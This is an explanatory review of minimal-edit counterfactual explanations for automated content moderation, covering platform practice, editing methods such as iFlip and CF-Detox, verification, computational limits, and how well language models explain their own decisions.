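# Minimal-edit counterfactual explanations for auditing automated content moderation

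## Automated moderation and the question a minimal edit answers

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform allows and what happens to the rest. On the largest platforms, software now makes many of those decisions. A minimal-edit counterfactual explanation accounts for such a decision by showing the smallest change to a post that would have led the software to decide differently. For example, a commenter might learn that a removed comment would have stayed up without its last two words. A *moderation model* is any automated system that decides whether a post can stay up.

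In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, York and McSherry (2026) trace automated moderation back to spam filters, lists of banned words and tools that match uploads against known illegal material. They write that conditions in 2020 favoured a much larger role for AI, because the pandemic suddenly shrank the human workforce while social media use surged. The EFF asked at the time that the new processes be temporary, but it now calls them a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

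Language models are the latest step in automating moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would bring more advanced AI into enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, keeping people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against a disabled account. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, states that AI has so far taken over half of all requests for human review, and that Meta plans for it to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a similar shift to "AI-first" moderation at TikTok.

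Meta and some of its employees give different accounts of whether moderation decisions are improving. In Meta's tests, its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true, since the average can improve while errors increase in particular languages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also states that less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter are wrongly removed. A rate of 0.1 percent would mean a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items. Because the rate is a share of all content, it doesn't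 show how often a removal is wrong.

### From a post to a decision

The older design is a scoring classifier. Engineers train it on posts that people have labelled, and it gives each new post x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the post breaks a rule. The platform picks a threshold τ and acts on the post if f(x) ≥ τ. Lowering τ catches more violations, but the system also acts on more posts that break no rule.

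The newer design gives a language model the rule itself. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons over it before returning a label and an explanation (Neumann and Turk, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). The policy can be short. The one in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) has three categories: hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or religion; offensive speech, which is profanity, insults or abuse that do not attack such a group; and normal speech. A developer can change the rule by rewriting a paragraph, though Neumann and Turk warn that a written policy cannot completely control a model's behaviour.

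In practice the two designs overlap. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, includes ShieldGemma, which takes in a post and a written policy, compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the post violates the policy, and applies a threshold of 0.5 to the result. It gives no reasons. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that does. It joins an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a label. The researchers apply a threshold to the probability of a violation, which they set on a separate batch of posts to get the balance of errors they want.

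Their example prompt also contains the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A decision about a comment may therefore depend on information outside the comment, and no edit to the comment's words would reveal that.

Some platforms chain several systems. Roblox, a gaming platform, filters chat with hand-made rules and small specialised models, and uses very large models for messages that the small ones classify with low confidence (*Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, 2026).

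The action that follows a decision varies too. The platform may remove a post, block it before anyone reads it, or demote it, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one Meta insider complains that harmless posts disappear from view this way. The platform may also penalise the account, with anything from a time-out to permanent closure. Each action can have a different threshold, and an edit that saves a comment from removal might still leave it demoted, so an explanation has to make clear which action it is about.

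### Where the counterfactual explanation comes from

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this type of explanation while scholars disagreed over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies also had reasons to keep their algorithms private, including trade secrets and the worry that people would game the system. The proposal avoided the dispute by explaining the decision without describing the algorithm.

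Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. In general, the system returned one result because certain inputs had certain values, and it would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Many different changes to the inputs might have produced the other result. The ideal explanation uses the one that departs least from reality, which they call the "closest possible world", a notion they take from philosophy.

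A counterfactual statement like this describes what a decision depends on, even when that dependence isn't sensible. In a footnote, Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, even though it is a poor reason for it. Likewise, a counterfactual can reveal that a moderation model's decision depends on a word unrelated to the rule. Wachter and colleagues also cite an earlier method for text, by David Martens and Foster Provost, that looked for words to delete from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult".

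A model's *decision boundary* separates the posts it allows from the posts it acts against. In a system with a threshold τ, the boundary is where the score equals τ. An edit is *valid* if rerunning the model on the edited post gives a different decision. A *minimal* edit is the smallest valid edit.

Which edit is smallest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, they asked what would have brought the prediction down to the average for all students. With an unscaled measure of distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an almost unchanged exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled the measure to account for how widely each quantity varies between students, the answer for the same student and model became a grade average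 of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. For a post, the measure might count characters, words or shifts in meaning, and any search for edits has to start with that choice.

### One removal, explained three ways

Take a mild, invented comment: "You people ruin every thread, get lost". Under the three-category policy above it looks like offensive speech. If "you people" referred to an ethnic group it might be hate speech, but only the rest of the thread could settle that. Suppose a moderation model gives the comment a score of 0.72 for offensive speech, and the platform removes everything from 0.5 upwards. (These scores, and those below, are invented as well.)

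| Explanation | What the poster might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule cited | "Your comment contains insults directed at a group" | Which words tipped the decision |
| Saliency map, which highlights the words that weighed most | The comment with "ruin" and "get lost" in colour | How much would have to change |
| Minimal edit | "You people ruin every thread" would have scored 0.44 and stayed up | Which rule was at stake, and whether the new version obeys it |

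Citing the rule is the familiar way to explain a moderation decision, and EU law already requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons. Language models can produce such citations on request. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models justify each decision in two or three sentences and copy out the exact policy passages behind it. A reader can check that a quoted passage exists, but it is much harder to check that it affected the decision, and Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it did. When they rewarded a model only for correct labels, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and a growing share of what remained was justification made to fit the label. This result comes from one training method, which they later changed, but it shows that a model can get better at labelling without its stated reasons getting any better.

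Saliency maps at least highlight parts of the text. Wachter and colleagues group them with methods that build a simple approximation of the model around a single input. They are sceptical of using any of these methods to explain decisions to lay people, because the estimates of a variable's importance can vary widely even in very simple cases. A more everyday problem is that a poster who sees "ruin" highlighted will probably change that word, and the score might drop only to 0.6.

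Anyone with access to the model can test a minimal edit by submitting the shorter comment and looking at the result. This seems to be the edit's best feature, but it shows only one way to change the model's decision. Deleting "get lost" works, and softening "ruin every thread" might also work, which is why Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest.

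A small edit can also mislead. If distance means the number of changed characters, writing "l0st" with a zero is a smaller edit than deleting two words, and it might get past a weak model with the insult intact. Wachter and colleagues noted early on that an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change computed to fool a classifier, is "a counterfactual by a different name".

### Who reads the edit

Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help the person affected by a decision, here the poster, to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. For the example comment, the most useful edit depends on which of these the poster wants to do. A poster who wants to repost the comment only needs to know to remove "get lost". For an appeal, it would be more useful to know that the comment would have stayed up with "trolls" in place of "people", because that suggests the model treated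 "people" as a reference to an ethnic or religious group.

In 2021, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up a Russian comment in which a supporter of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". According to the Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia*, Facebook counted "cowardly" as an attack on a private person's character, but not "bot". Deleting "cowardly" would have kept the comment from being removed. The comment would also have stayed up if only bystanders had reported it, because Facebook enforced that rule only when the target of the insult made the report. Rewording the comment could not have revealed this condition.

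Human moderators need an edit to see whether the model reacted to the violation or to something incidental, and they may have little time to look. Facebook reviewed the appeal in the "cowardly bot" case within four minutes, which it described as normal. The EFF wants human moderators to decide all such appeals and users to be able to supply context. A moderator who can see that the whole decision rested on "people" would know to check the thread above the comment next.

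An outside auditor cares more about the pattern across thousands of comments than about any single one. The EFF asks companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, conflict zones and languages with little training data. According to leaked Meta documents it cites, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time. Such a rate shows that something is wrong, but not what in the content triggers the deletions. This is hardest to determine with models such as ShieldGemma, which give no written reasons. *Policy Over Purpose* points out that this lack of reasons obscures which features of the text drive the score.

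Edits could help fill this gap, within limits that Wachter and colleagues set out. If the counterfactual for one person changes that person's race, then race affected the decision. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it reveals only some of the things the decision depends on. As evidence of systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues trust large-scale statistics more than explanations of individual decisions.

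### What platforms show their users

In their public descriptions of how they notify users, Meta and Roblox don't mention a feature that shows people a tested minimal edit, though both have something close. Practice at YouTube, TikTok, Reddit or X may differ.

In March 2026, Roblox began automatically rewriting profane chat messages, so that "Hurry tf up!" might reach other players as "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat is notified that the text has changed, and the sender sees what the rules do not allow. The result looks like a minimal edit, but Roblox rewrites messages to keep conversations going and does not claim that the new wording is the smallest change that would have passed. The original message still counts as a violation against the sender.

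Meta's version came out of the Oversight Board's "cowardly bot" case. The Board recommended that whenever Facebook removes a post because a single word or phrase makes a negative character claim, it should promptly tell the user, who could then repost the rest. This amounts to asking for a minimal edit. Meta responded with a warning that appears before it takes any enforcement action. According to Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations*, the warning told people their post might break a policy and let them read the policy, delete the post and try again without the offending content. Over twelve weeks in 2023, Meta showed it on more than 100 million pieces of content, and people deleted their posts more than 20 percent of the time. Meta's description does not mention pointing to the words at fault, which was central to the Board's request. The deletion rate also doesn't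 show how many people found a milder wording and how many gave up.

Critics of automated moderation have not pressed platforms to show people what they could have written instead. The EFF, for example, makes eight recommendations, including openness about when platforms use automation, regular bias audits and appeals to a human being, but it does not recommend this kind of explanation.

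## How a minimal edit is generated and checked

Finding a minimal edit takes two programs. An editor generates changed versions of the post, and the moderation model classifies each version as it would a new post. Recent editors are mostly language models. They can work without access to the moderation model's internals, as long as someone can run posts through it.

The goal of the search fits in one line. Let x be the original post, x′ an edited version, and d(x, x′) the distance between them. Let D(x) be the decision that follows from the score f(x), either "remove" or "allow". The minimal edit is

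x* = argmin d(x, x′) subject to D(x′) ≠ D(x)

where "argmin" means the x′ that makes the distance smallest. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, apply nearly the same formula to toxic comments. They write f for the decision itself, so their condition reads f(x′) ≠ f(x), and they use a general cost in place of plain distance.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) presents the strict version alongside a softer one proposed by Wachter and colleagues. The softer version drops the condition that the edit must produce the desired output, and instead minimises a sum, ℓ + λ·d(x, x′), where ℓ measures how far the model's output still is from the desired one and λ sets how much distance counts. This is easier to search, especially when the program can calculate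 which direction lowers the score. But if λ is high, the edit with the best total may be a tiny one that leaves the post just above the threshold, so someone still has to run the edited post through the model and check the decision.

### What counts as a small change

The usual measure for text is word-level edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the text makes distances comparable between long and short posts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this normalised form but warns that distance and flip rate only approximate the quality of an edit.

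A second measure compares meanings. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

s(x, x′) = e(x)·e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

Researchers usually check fluency as well, because a classifier may accept gibberish. They measure it by perplexity, which is low for predictable text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the words, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each word given the words before it.

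To compare the measures, take the example comment, "You people ruin every thread, get lost", and suppose that all four of these versions would stay up:

| Edited comment | Characters changed | Words changed | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You people ruin every thread, get l0st" | 1 | 1 | None |
| "You trolls ruin every thread, get lost" | 4 | 1 | Different target |
| "You people ruin every thread" | 10 | 2 | Dismissal gone |
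| "You people derail every discussion, please leave" | About 20 | 4 | Same complaint, more politely |

If edits are measured by the number of words changed, "l0st" loses its lead and ties with "trolls". A good measure of meaning might favour the polite rewrite over the deletion, although the rewrite changes twice as many words. A poster might also like the polite rewrite best, but an auditor would learn little from it, because any of its four changes could be the one that altered the moderation decision.

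### From deleting words to rewriting posts

The earliest method for editing text was the word-deleting one that Wachter and colleagues cited. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), looked for a minimal set of words to delete, and tested this on web pages that advertisers might want to avoid. For one page, deleting the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" would have made the classifier drop the label "adult". "Welcome" makes sense in this list because adult sites often open with a greeting and a request to confirm one's age.

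"Minimal" has a weaker meaning here than in the formula. As Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, it means that the set is irreducible, so no smaller part of it would change the result on its own. A completely different set might still be shorter. Irreducibility is useful because anyone can check it. A set of six words has 62 smaller non-empty parts, so 62 reruns are enough to test them all.

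Later methods replaced words as well as deleting them. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) sorts the methods into four families: manual editing, models trained to meet several objectives at once, two-stage methods that find the important words and then replace them, and direct prompts to a large language model. MiCE and TIGTEC are two-stage methods. MiCE chooses which words to change using the classifier's gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each word. TIGTEC masks important words one after another, has a small language model fill the gaps, and keeps several promising versions as it goes. Polyjuice instead fine-tunes GPT-2, an early generative model, to write the altered text.

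### The iFlip loop

A single prompt to a language model often produces an edit that doesn't change the classifier's decision. iFlip, a method from January 2026, therefore gives the model several attempts and feedback on what went wrong. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) describe the method in three steps in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*.

1. **Generate.** The editor receives the original text, the label that the classifier gave it, and the label to aim for. It writes a first draft.
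2. **Verify.** The classifier labels the draft. If the label is the desired one, the program returns the draft and stops.
3. **Refine.** If not, the editor receives the original, the failed draft and some feedback, and writes a new draft for the classifier to label. In the main experiments this could happen up to five times.

The feedback takes three forms. Confidence feedback is the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen label. Feature attribution gives the content of a saliency map as a list of words. Natural-language feedback is the editor's written critique of its own failed draft. Wang and colleagues also tried combining all three.

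Here is the loop on the example comment, again with invented scores. This time the moderation model has a threshold of 0.80 and gives the original 0.91. The editor first softens the verb to get "You people derail every thread, get lost", which fails with a score of 0.84. The confidence feedback is that score, the attribution list has "get lost" at the top, and the written critique might be that the comment still ends by telling people to go away. The editor then writes "You people derail every thread", which scores 0.77, and the loop stops.

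The result is valid, but it changes three words, and the change from "ruin" to "derail" may be left over from the failed draft. If "You people ruin every thread" scores 0.79, deleting "get lost" was enough, and running the model once more would have shown this. iFlip doesn't check for this, because it returns the first valid edit it finds.

### How much the loop helps

Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on film reviews (IMDb), news stories (AG News) and pairs of sentences (SNLI). For SNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise. Three language models edited the texts to try to change the labels assigned by the classifier, BERT, which is a much smaller and older language model. None of the data came from content moderation.

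Averaged over all settings, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8 percent relative to three earlier methods and lowered similarity by 4.95 percent, but individual results vary a lot. The table compares iFlip with FIZLE, which prompts the editor once for a minimal edit, using Qwen3-32B as the editor. Each cell gives the flip rate followed by the embedding similarity.

| Dataset | FIZLE | iFlip, written critique | iFlip, combined feedback |
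|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.684 / 0.900 | 0.980 / 0.878 | 0.970 / 0.868 |
| News stories | 0.164 / 0.864 | 0.732 / 0.536 | 0.975 / 0.465 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the premise | 0.454 / 0.901 | 0.596 / 0.895 | 0.512 / 0.916 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the hypothesis | 0.524 / 0.918 | 0.754 / 0.906 | 0.607 / 0.932 |

On news stories, the flip rate rises from 0.164 to 0.975, but similarity falls by nearly half, so the edits are hard to call minimal. This is probably because turning a sports story into a business story requires changing most of its subject matter, whereas a few words can reverse the verdict of a film review. A comment containing one insult may need only a small edit, like a film review, while a post that is hateful throughout may need a larger one, like a news story. This is guesswork without tests on moderation data.

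It is also unclear how much the feedback helps. On film reviews, Qwen3-32B needed an average of only 0.05 rounds of refinement, so at least 95 percent of its first drafts must have worked. The gain over FIZLE there seems to come mostly from a better first draft. Wang and colleagues also tested their smallest editor with randomly chosen words in place of the list of important ones. The flip rate on news stories was then 0.794, against 0.742 with no feedback and 0.802 with the best genuine list. When the editor changed SNLI premises, the random words did better than any real feedback (0.672, against 0.660 for confidence). Making several attempts and testing them reliably may matter more than the content of the feedback.

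When the researchers let the smallest editor continue after it had found a valid edit, the flip rate with confidence feedback dropped from 0.964 to 0.677 on film reviews and from 0.784 to 0.507 on news, because later rounds undid edits that had worked. A program could avoid this by saving every valid edit and returning the closest one. Similarity also falls faster after the fourth round, and Wang and colleagues suggest stopping after three or four rounds when closeness is important.

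Only three participants rated the edits, using ten news stories. On a six-point scale of overall satisfaction, edits from iFlip with written critiques averaged 5.13, and those from FIZLE averaged 2.93. The participants largely agreed. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how posters or moderators would react.

The trade-off between flipping the decision and staying close to the original text also occurs with specially trained editors. *Macro* (2026) trains an editor for several languages by rewarding edits with desirable properties. Removing the reward for small edits produced more flips, but the edits were larger and the results less similar to the original.

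### Editors for toxic text

Bhan and colleagues did build an editor for toxic text. Their CF-Detox, first released in May 2024, applies TIGTEC to a classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic comments. It minimises a cost of the softer kind:

c = −(p − 0.3·d), with d = ½(1 − s)

Here p is the probability that the edited text is non-toxic and s is its embedding similarity to the original. In this formula, a gain of 0.1 in p offsets a very large drop in s, about 0.67. The edits still stay fairly close to the originals, probably because the editor replaces words one at a time. On one dataset, about 95 percent of the first versions changed five words or fewer.

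CF-Detox also has the clean-up step that iFlip lacks. In one example, its first edit replaced an expletive with "hell" but also changed "you" to "they". The program estimates how much each change contributed to the new decision, then uses these estimates to search again and avoid needless changes. This step increased word-level closeness to the original by at most about 5 percent on average, with the largest gain on DynaHate, a collection of hateful comments that are difficult for classifiers.

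On DynaHate, a toxicity classifier that had not guided the search accepted 82.9 percent of CF-Detox's edits as non-toxic, compared with 92.3 percent of those from CondBERT, an older detoxification tool. But CF-Detox preserved much more of the text, with a similarity of 86.4 percent against CondBERT's 68.8. The pattern was the same on two other datasets, one of microaggressions and one of offensive posts. The acceptance rates measure how well edits made for one model work on another, so they are not strictly flip rates.

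Five annotators then ranked the output of CF-Detox and three other tools by toxicity, for 20 texts from each dataset. They ranked CondBERT's versions the least toxic on DynaHate and the microaggressions, in line with the automatic scores. They did not judge whether the edits kept the meaning, so the main claim for CF-Detox depends on the embedding measure.

More recent work on hateful text has mostly had other aims. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that a general language model can detoxify text without a specialised classifier, but it aims to clean training data, and the cleaned text need not be the acceptable version closest to the original. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has language models swap one social group for another in Dutch sentences to test whether a detector treats the groups alike. A fair detector would often give both versions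 the same decision. Goethals and colleagues do search for edits that change the outcome, but they edit the prompts that lead a language model to write toxic text. They replace words with underscores, first one at a time and then in larger sets. One word is usually enough, and their toxicity explanations average 1.08 words for one model and 1.15 for another.

### Checking the edit

Testing an edited post once is enough for a classifier like BERT, which gives the same text the same score every time. A moderation model that writes out its reasoning may decide differently from one run to the next. Suppose it removes a certain comment in 90 percent of runs. If an editor tries 20 changes that don't affect this rate and tests each one once, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will look like a valid edit.

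Goethals and colleagues deal with this by running every version several times and comparing an overall score with a threshold. They used 100 runs per version in their toxicity tests and 10 in their other tests. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the true removal rate is 50 percent, the observed rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points with 10 runs and about 5 with 100. Whether an edit counts as valid also depends on the chosen threshold. Under a majority rule, an edit that lowers removals from 90 percent of runs to 45 is valid, but a poster who relied on it would still lose the comment almost half the time.

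The tests also have to use the right model. The moderation model itself determines whether a counterfactual edit is valid, so no substitute judge is necessary. A judge model's errors would matter when checking whether the edited post still breaks the rule. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied edits meant to change a text's true label, such as turning a good review into a bad one. It compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants, and even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human one by an average of about 23 percentage points.

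If the moderation model proposed the edit itself, the edit should be tested in a new context window so that the original post cannot influence the second decision, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains. An edit that is valid for one model may not be valid for another, so a platform that updates its moderation model would have to test its old edits again. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus tried edits made for BERT on the similar classifier RoBERTa, the flip rate on news stories fell from 0.732 to 0.618 for Qwen3-32B with written critiques.

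Other checks concern the text. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one Claude model rewrites texts to change or remove signs of a person's gender, and a second judges each rewrite, seeing only the two versions and the target. Five automatic checks follow, including one that the text has changed and one that its length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. Limits like these need adjusting for moderation. Deleting "get lost" from a seven-word comment leaves five words, a ratio of 0.71, so the length check would reject a good edit.

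### Why the smallest edit is out of reach

Checking that an edit works is quick, but checking that no smaller edit works is usually slow. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 70,000 ways to replace one word in the seven-word comment. There are about 2.1 billion ways to replace two, because there are 21 ways to choose the two words and about 100 million pairs of replacements for each choice. A classifier that handles 100 comments per second would take 12 minutes to check all the one-word replacements and eight months to check the two-word replacements. There are about 35 trillion three-word replacements.

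Exhaustive search is feasible in a few cases. A program can find the smallest deletion for certain in a seven-word comment, because there are only 127 ways to delete one or more of the words. It could also prove that no single-word edit works by testing all 70,000 replacements, seven deletions and about 80,000 insertions. At the same speed, that test takes around 25 minutes for one short comment, which is practical for a disputed case but too slow for an audit of thousands. It would take far longer if the moderation model were a large language model.

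A better search can skip most of these candidates, but there are theoretical limits to how much it can help. If a classifier adds up a weight for each word, the smallest deletion is easy to find by removing the words with the largest weights until the total drops below the threshold. In a neural network with several layers, the effect of one word depends on the others. For example, "people" might matter only while "get lost" is present. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, for such networks, determining whether a change of at most k features can flip the decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for doing it.

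Artelt and colleagues prove that in several settings it is computationally hard even to guarantee that an edit is close to the smallest possible, for example no more than twice that size. They add that existing methods generally find some valid change but cannot certify that it is the best. The hardness results describe the worst case, mostly for inputs made of yes-or-no features, and a particular comment may be easy. But a platform will rarely be able to prove it if it tells a poster "this is the smallest change". An auditor can check the claim "the smallest change we found" if the platform also reports the distance measure and the number of versions tried.

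### Edits to images and memes

For images, even making the intended change is difficult. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts with an image that violates a written safety policy. A language model writes a short instruction for removing the violation, and an image editor carries it out. Another model then answers roughly five yes-or-no questions about the result, some on what should have changed and some on what should have stayed the same. In one example, this check showed that the editor had needlessly altered a flag.

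72 percent of the edits failed the check, and the researchers rejected 23 percent of those that passed, leaving about one in five. The final set contained 1,510 pairs of images. The researchers only edited images from unsafe to safe, because an unsafe image usually has one offending feature, while a safe one can become unsafe in many ways.

The edit in these pairs is meant to change the correct label under the policy, whereas a minimal edit must change a moderation model's decision. When Helbling and colleagues showed eight models the pairs and the policy, often no model changed its decision, and the most common error was to call both images safe. GPT-4o classified 63.1 percent of the images correctly, compared with 68.1 percent on the dataset the originals came from. A pair can expose a model's blind spot, but it can explain a removal only if the model removed one image and allowed the other.

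Minimal edits to memes require a way to measure changes across both words and pictures. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a model to identify whether the hate comes from the image, the text or both, and then generates a new image or a new caption. Replacing the whole image is a large change, even if the caption is unchanged. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, present a dataset of 9,895 memes that marks the small detail on which each label depends and records whether it lies in the text, the image or the combination. An editor could use such annotations to target its changes, but it would still need a rule for whether swapping one word is a smaller edit than painting out one symbol.

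## Whether a language model can explain its own decision with an edit

Searching for an edit from outside can take dozens or thousands of requests to the moderation model. If that model is a language model, an auditor can instead ask it what would have changed its decision, which takes one more request. The model's answer is called a *self-generated edit*.

Suppose a language model removes the example comment, "You people ruin every thread, get lost", and a moderator asks it for a version it would have allowed. The model might offer "I disagree with some of the comments here", which would almost certainly stay up but does not show which words in the original mattered. If the moderator asks for the smallest possible change, the model might offer "You folks ruin every thread, get lost" and then remove that version too.

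Both answers sound reasonable, so neither is evidence until the platform reruns the edited comment in a fresh context with the same policy and settings as the original decision.

### How far the edits miss

Rerunning the model on an edited text shows whether the edit changes the model's decision, but not whether a smaller edit would have changed it too. For ordinary text, checking the smaller edits usually takes too many reruns. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using questions with few possible inputs. In one, a model reads a person's age and education level and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 education levels make only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers collected the model's prediction for every one. They did the same for 1,600 possible houses, where the model predicts whether the price is above $1.5 million,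 and 1,936 possible patients, where it predicts whether the person has heart disease. Each house and patient is described by four features.

Because every prediction is recorded, a program can look up the smallest edit that actually changes the model's prediction. The model doesn't have to be right about real incomes, because the edit only has to explain what it predicted.

The researchers measured distance with a formula called Gower's distance. It expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's full range and then averages over the p features:

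d(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Shrinking a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, for example, is a change of 500 out of a range of 9,500. Averaged over four features, that gives a distance of about 0.013. The *excess distance* of an edit x′ is how much further it goes than the true minimal edit x*:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

An excess of 0 means the edit is as small as possible, and an excess of 1 would be the full width of the dataset.

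The study tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each received two kinds of request, in separate continuations of the original conversation. One asked for revised data that would have changed the model's answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision, explained the distance formula, and told the model to go just past its decision boundary.

| Question | Request | Flip rate, average of seven models | Flip rate, o3 | Excess distance of valid edits, o3 |
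|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97.14% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36.30% | 49.58% | 0.02 |
| House price | Any edit | 95.62% | 100% | 0.42 |
| House price | Smallest edit | 19.62% | 40.34% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 97.85% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27.15% | 31.75% | 0.02 |

When the models were free to make any edit, they overshot. For a house that needed to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 answered 46 percent of the time with the largest house allowed: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This edit changes the prediction but doesn't show where the decision boundary is. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually stopped before the boundary, and the prediction stayed the same.

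The low excess distances for the smallest edits overstate the models' performance because they cover only valid edits, and a small edit tends to be valid only if the original was already close to the boundary. Across all cases, the models found an exact minimal edit 2.89 percent of the time on average when any valid edit was acceptable, and 14.9 percent of the time when asked for the smallest. No model got above 32 percent on any of the three questions.

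On house prices, 40.34 percent of o3's attempts at a smallest edit were valid and 23.9 percent were exactly minimal, so more than half of its valid edits were the smallest possible. A platform that reran every edit and discarded the failures would be left with fairly good ones, though mostly for borderline cases.

### Why the models stop short

In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, unstable decisions and unlucky phrasing explained few of the failed edits. The researchers gave the model 50 versions of the income question, written by o3, and turned up the randomness of its answers. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the decision boundary, and 91.4 percent of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. This check covered one model and a question with two features. A moderation policy with vague terms such as "abuse" could easily produce a wider band of unstable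 decisions.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain much either. The researchers gave each model a starting house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest. Guessing would score 25 percent. The models that don't reason at length before answering scored between 58 and 72 percent, so poor arithmetic may well hold them back. But o3 scored 100 percent and still failed on most of its smallest edits.

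The remaining difficulty is that a model has to predict its own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on house prices. The model never explicitly tried to predict in these traces how it would answer the question about the revised house. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan for proposing a revision, predicting its own answer, adjusting the revision, and repeating this for at least five candidates. It followed the plan, but the flip rate rose only from 21.44 to 23.34 percent, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

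The researchers' suggested explanation is that training rewards a model for knowledge of the outside world but never for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. They leave open whether this is a fundamental limit. If they are right, a model that explains why it removed "get lost" is probably drawing on what people generally find rude. That is a sensible guess at the policy, but it doesn't show where the model's own threshold for removal lies.

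### Larger models do better on text

Results on ordinary text are more favourable. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model labelled film reviews and pairs of sentences, edited the texts to change its own label, and then labelled the edited versions.

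With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own label on only 3 percent of the film reviews, compared with 82.4 percent for the largest. For Qwen, the rate rose from 16.6 to 94.0 percent. Over all the settings, each doubling in model size went with an average increase of 11.9 percentage points, but the gains can level off quickly. On film reviews, Llama gained 77 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but less than 3 points between 8 billion and 70 billion.

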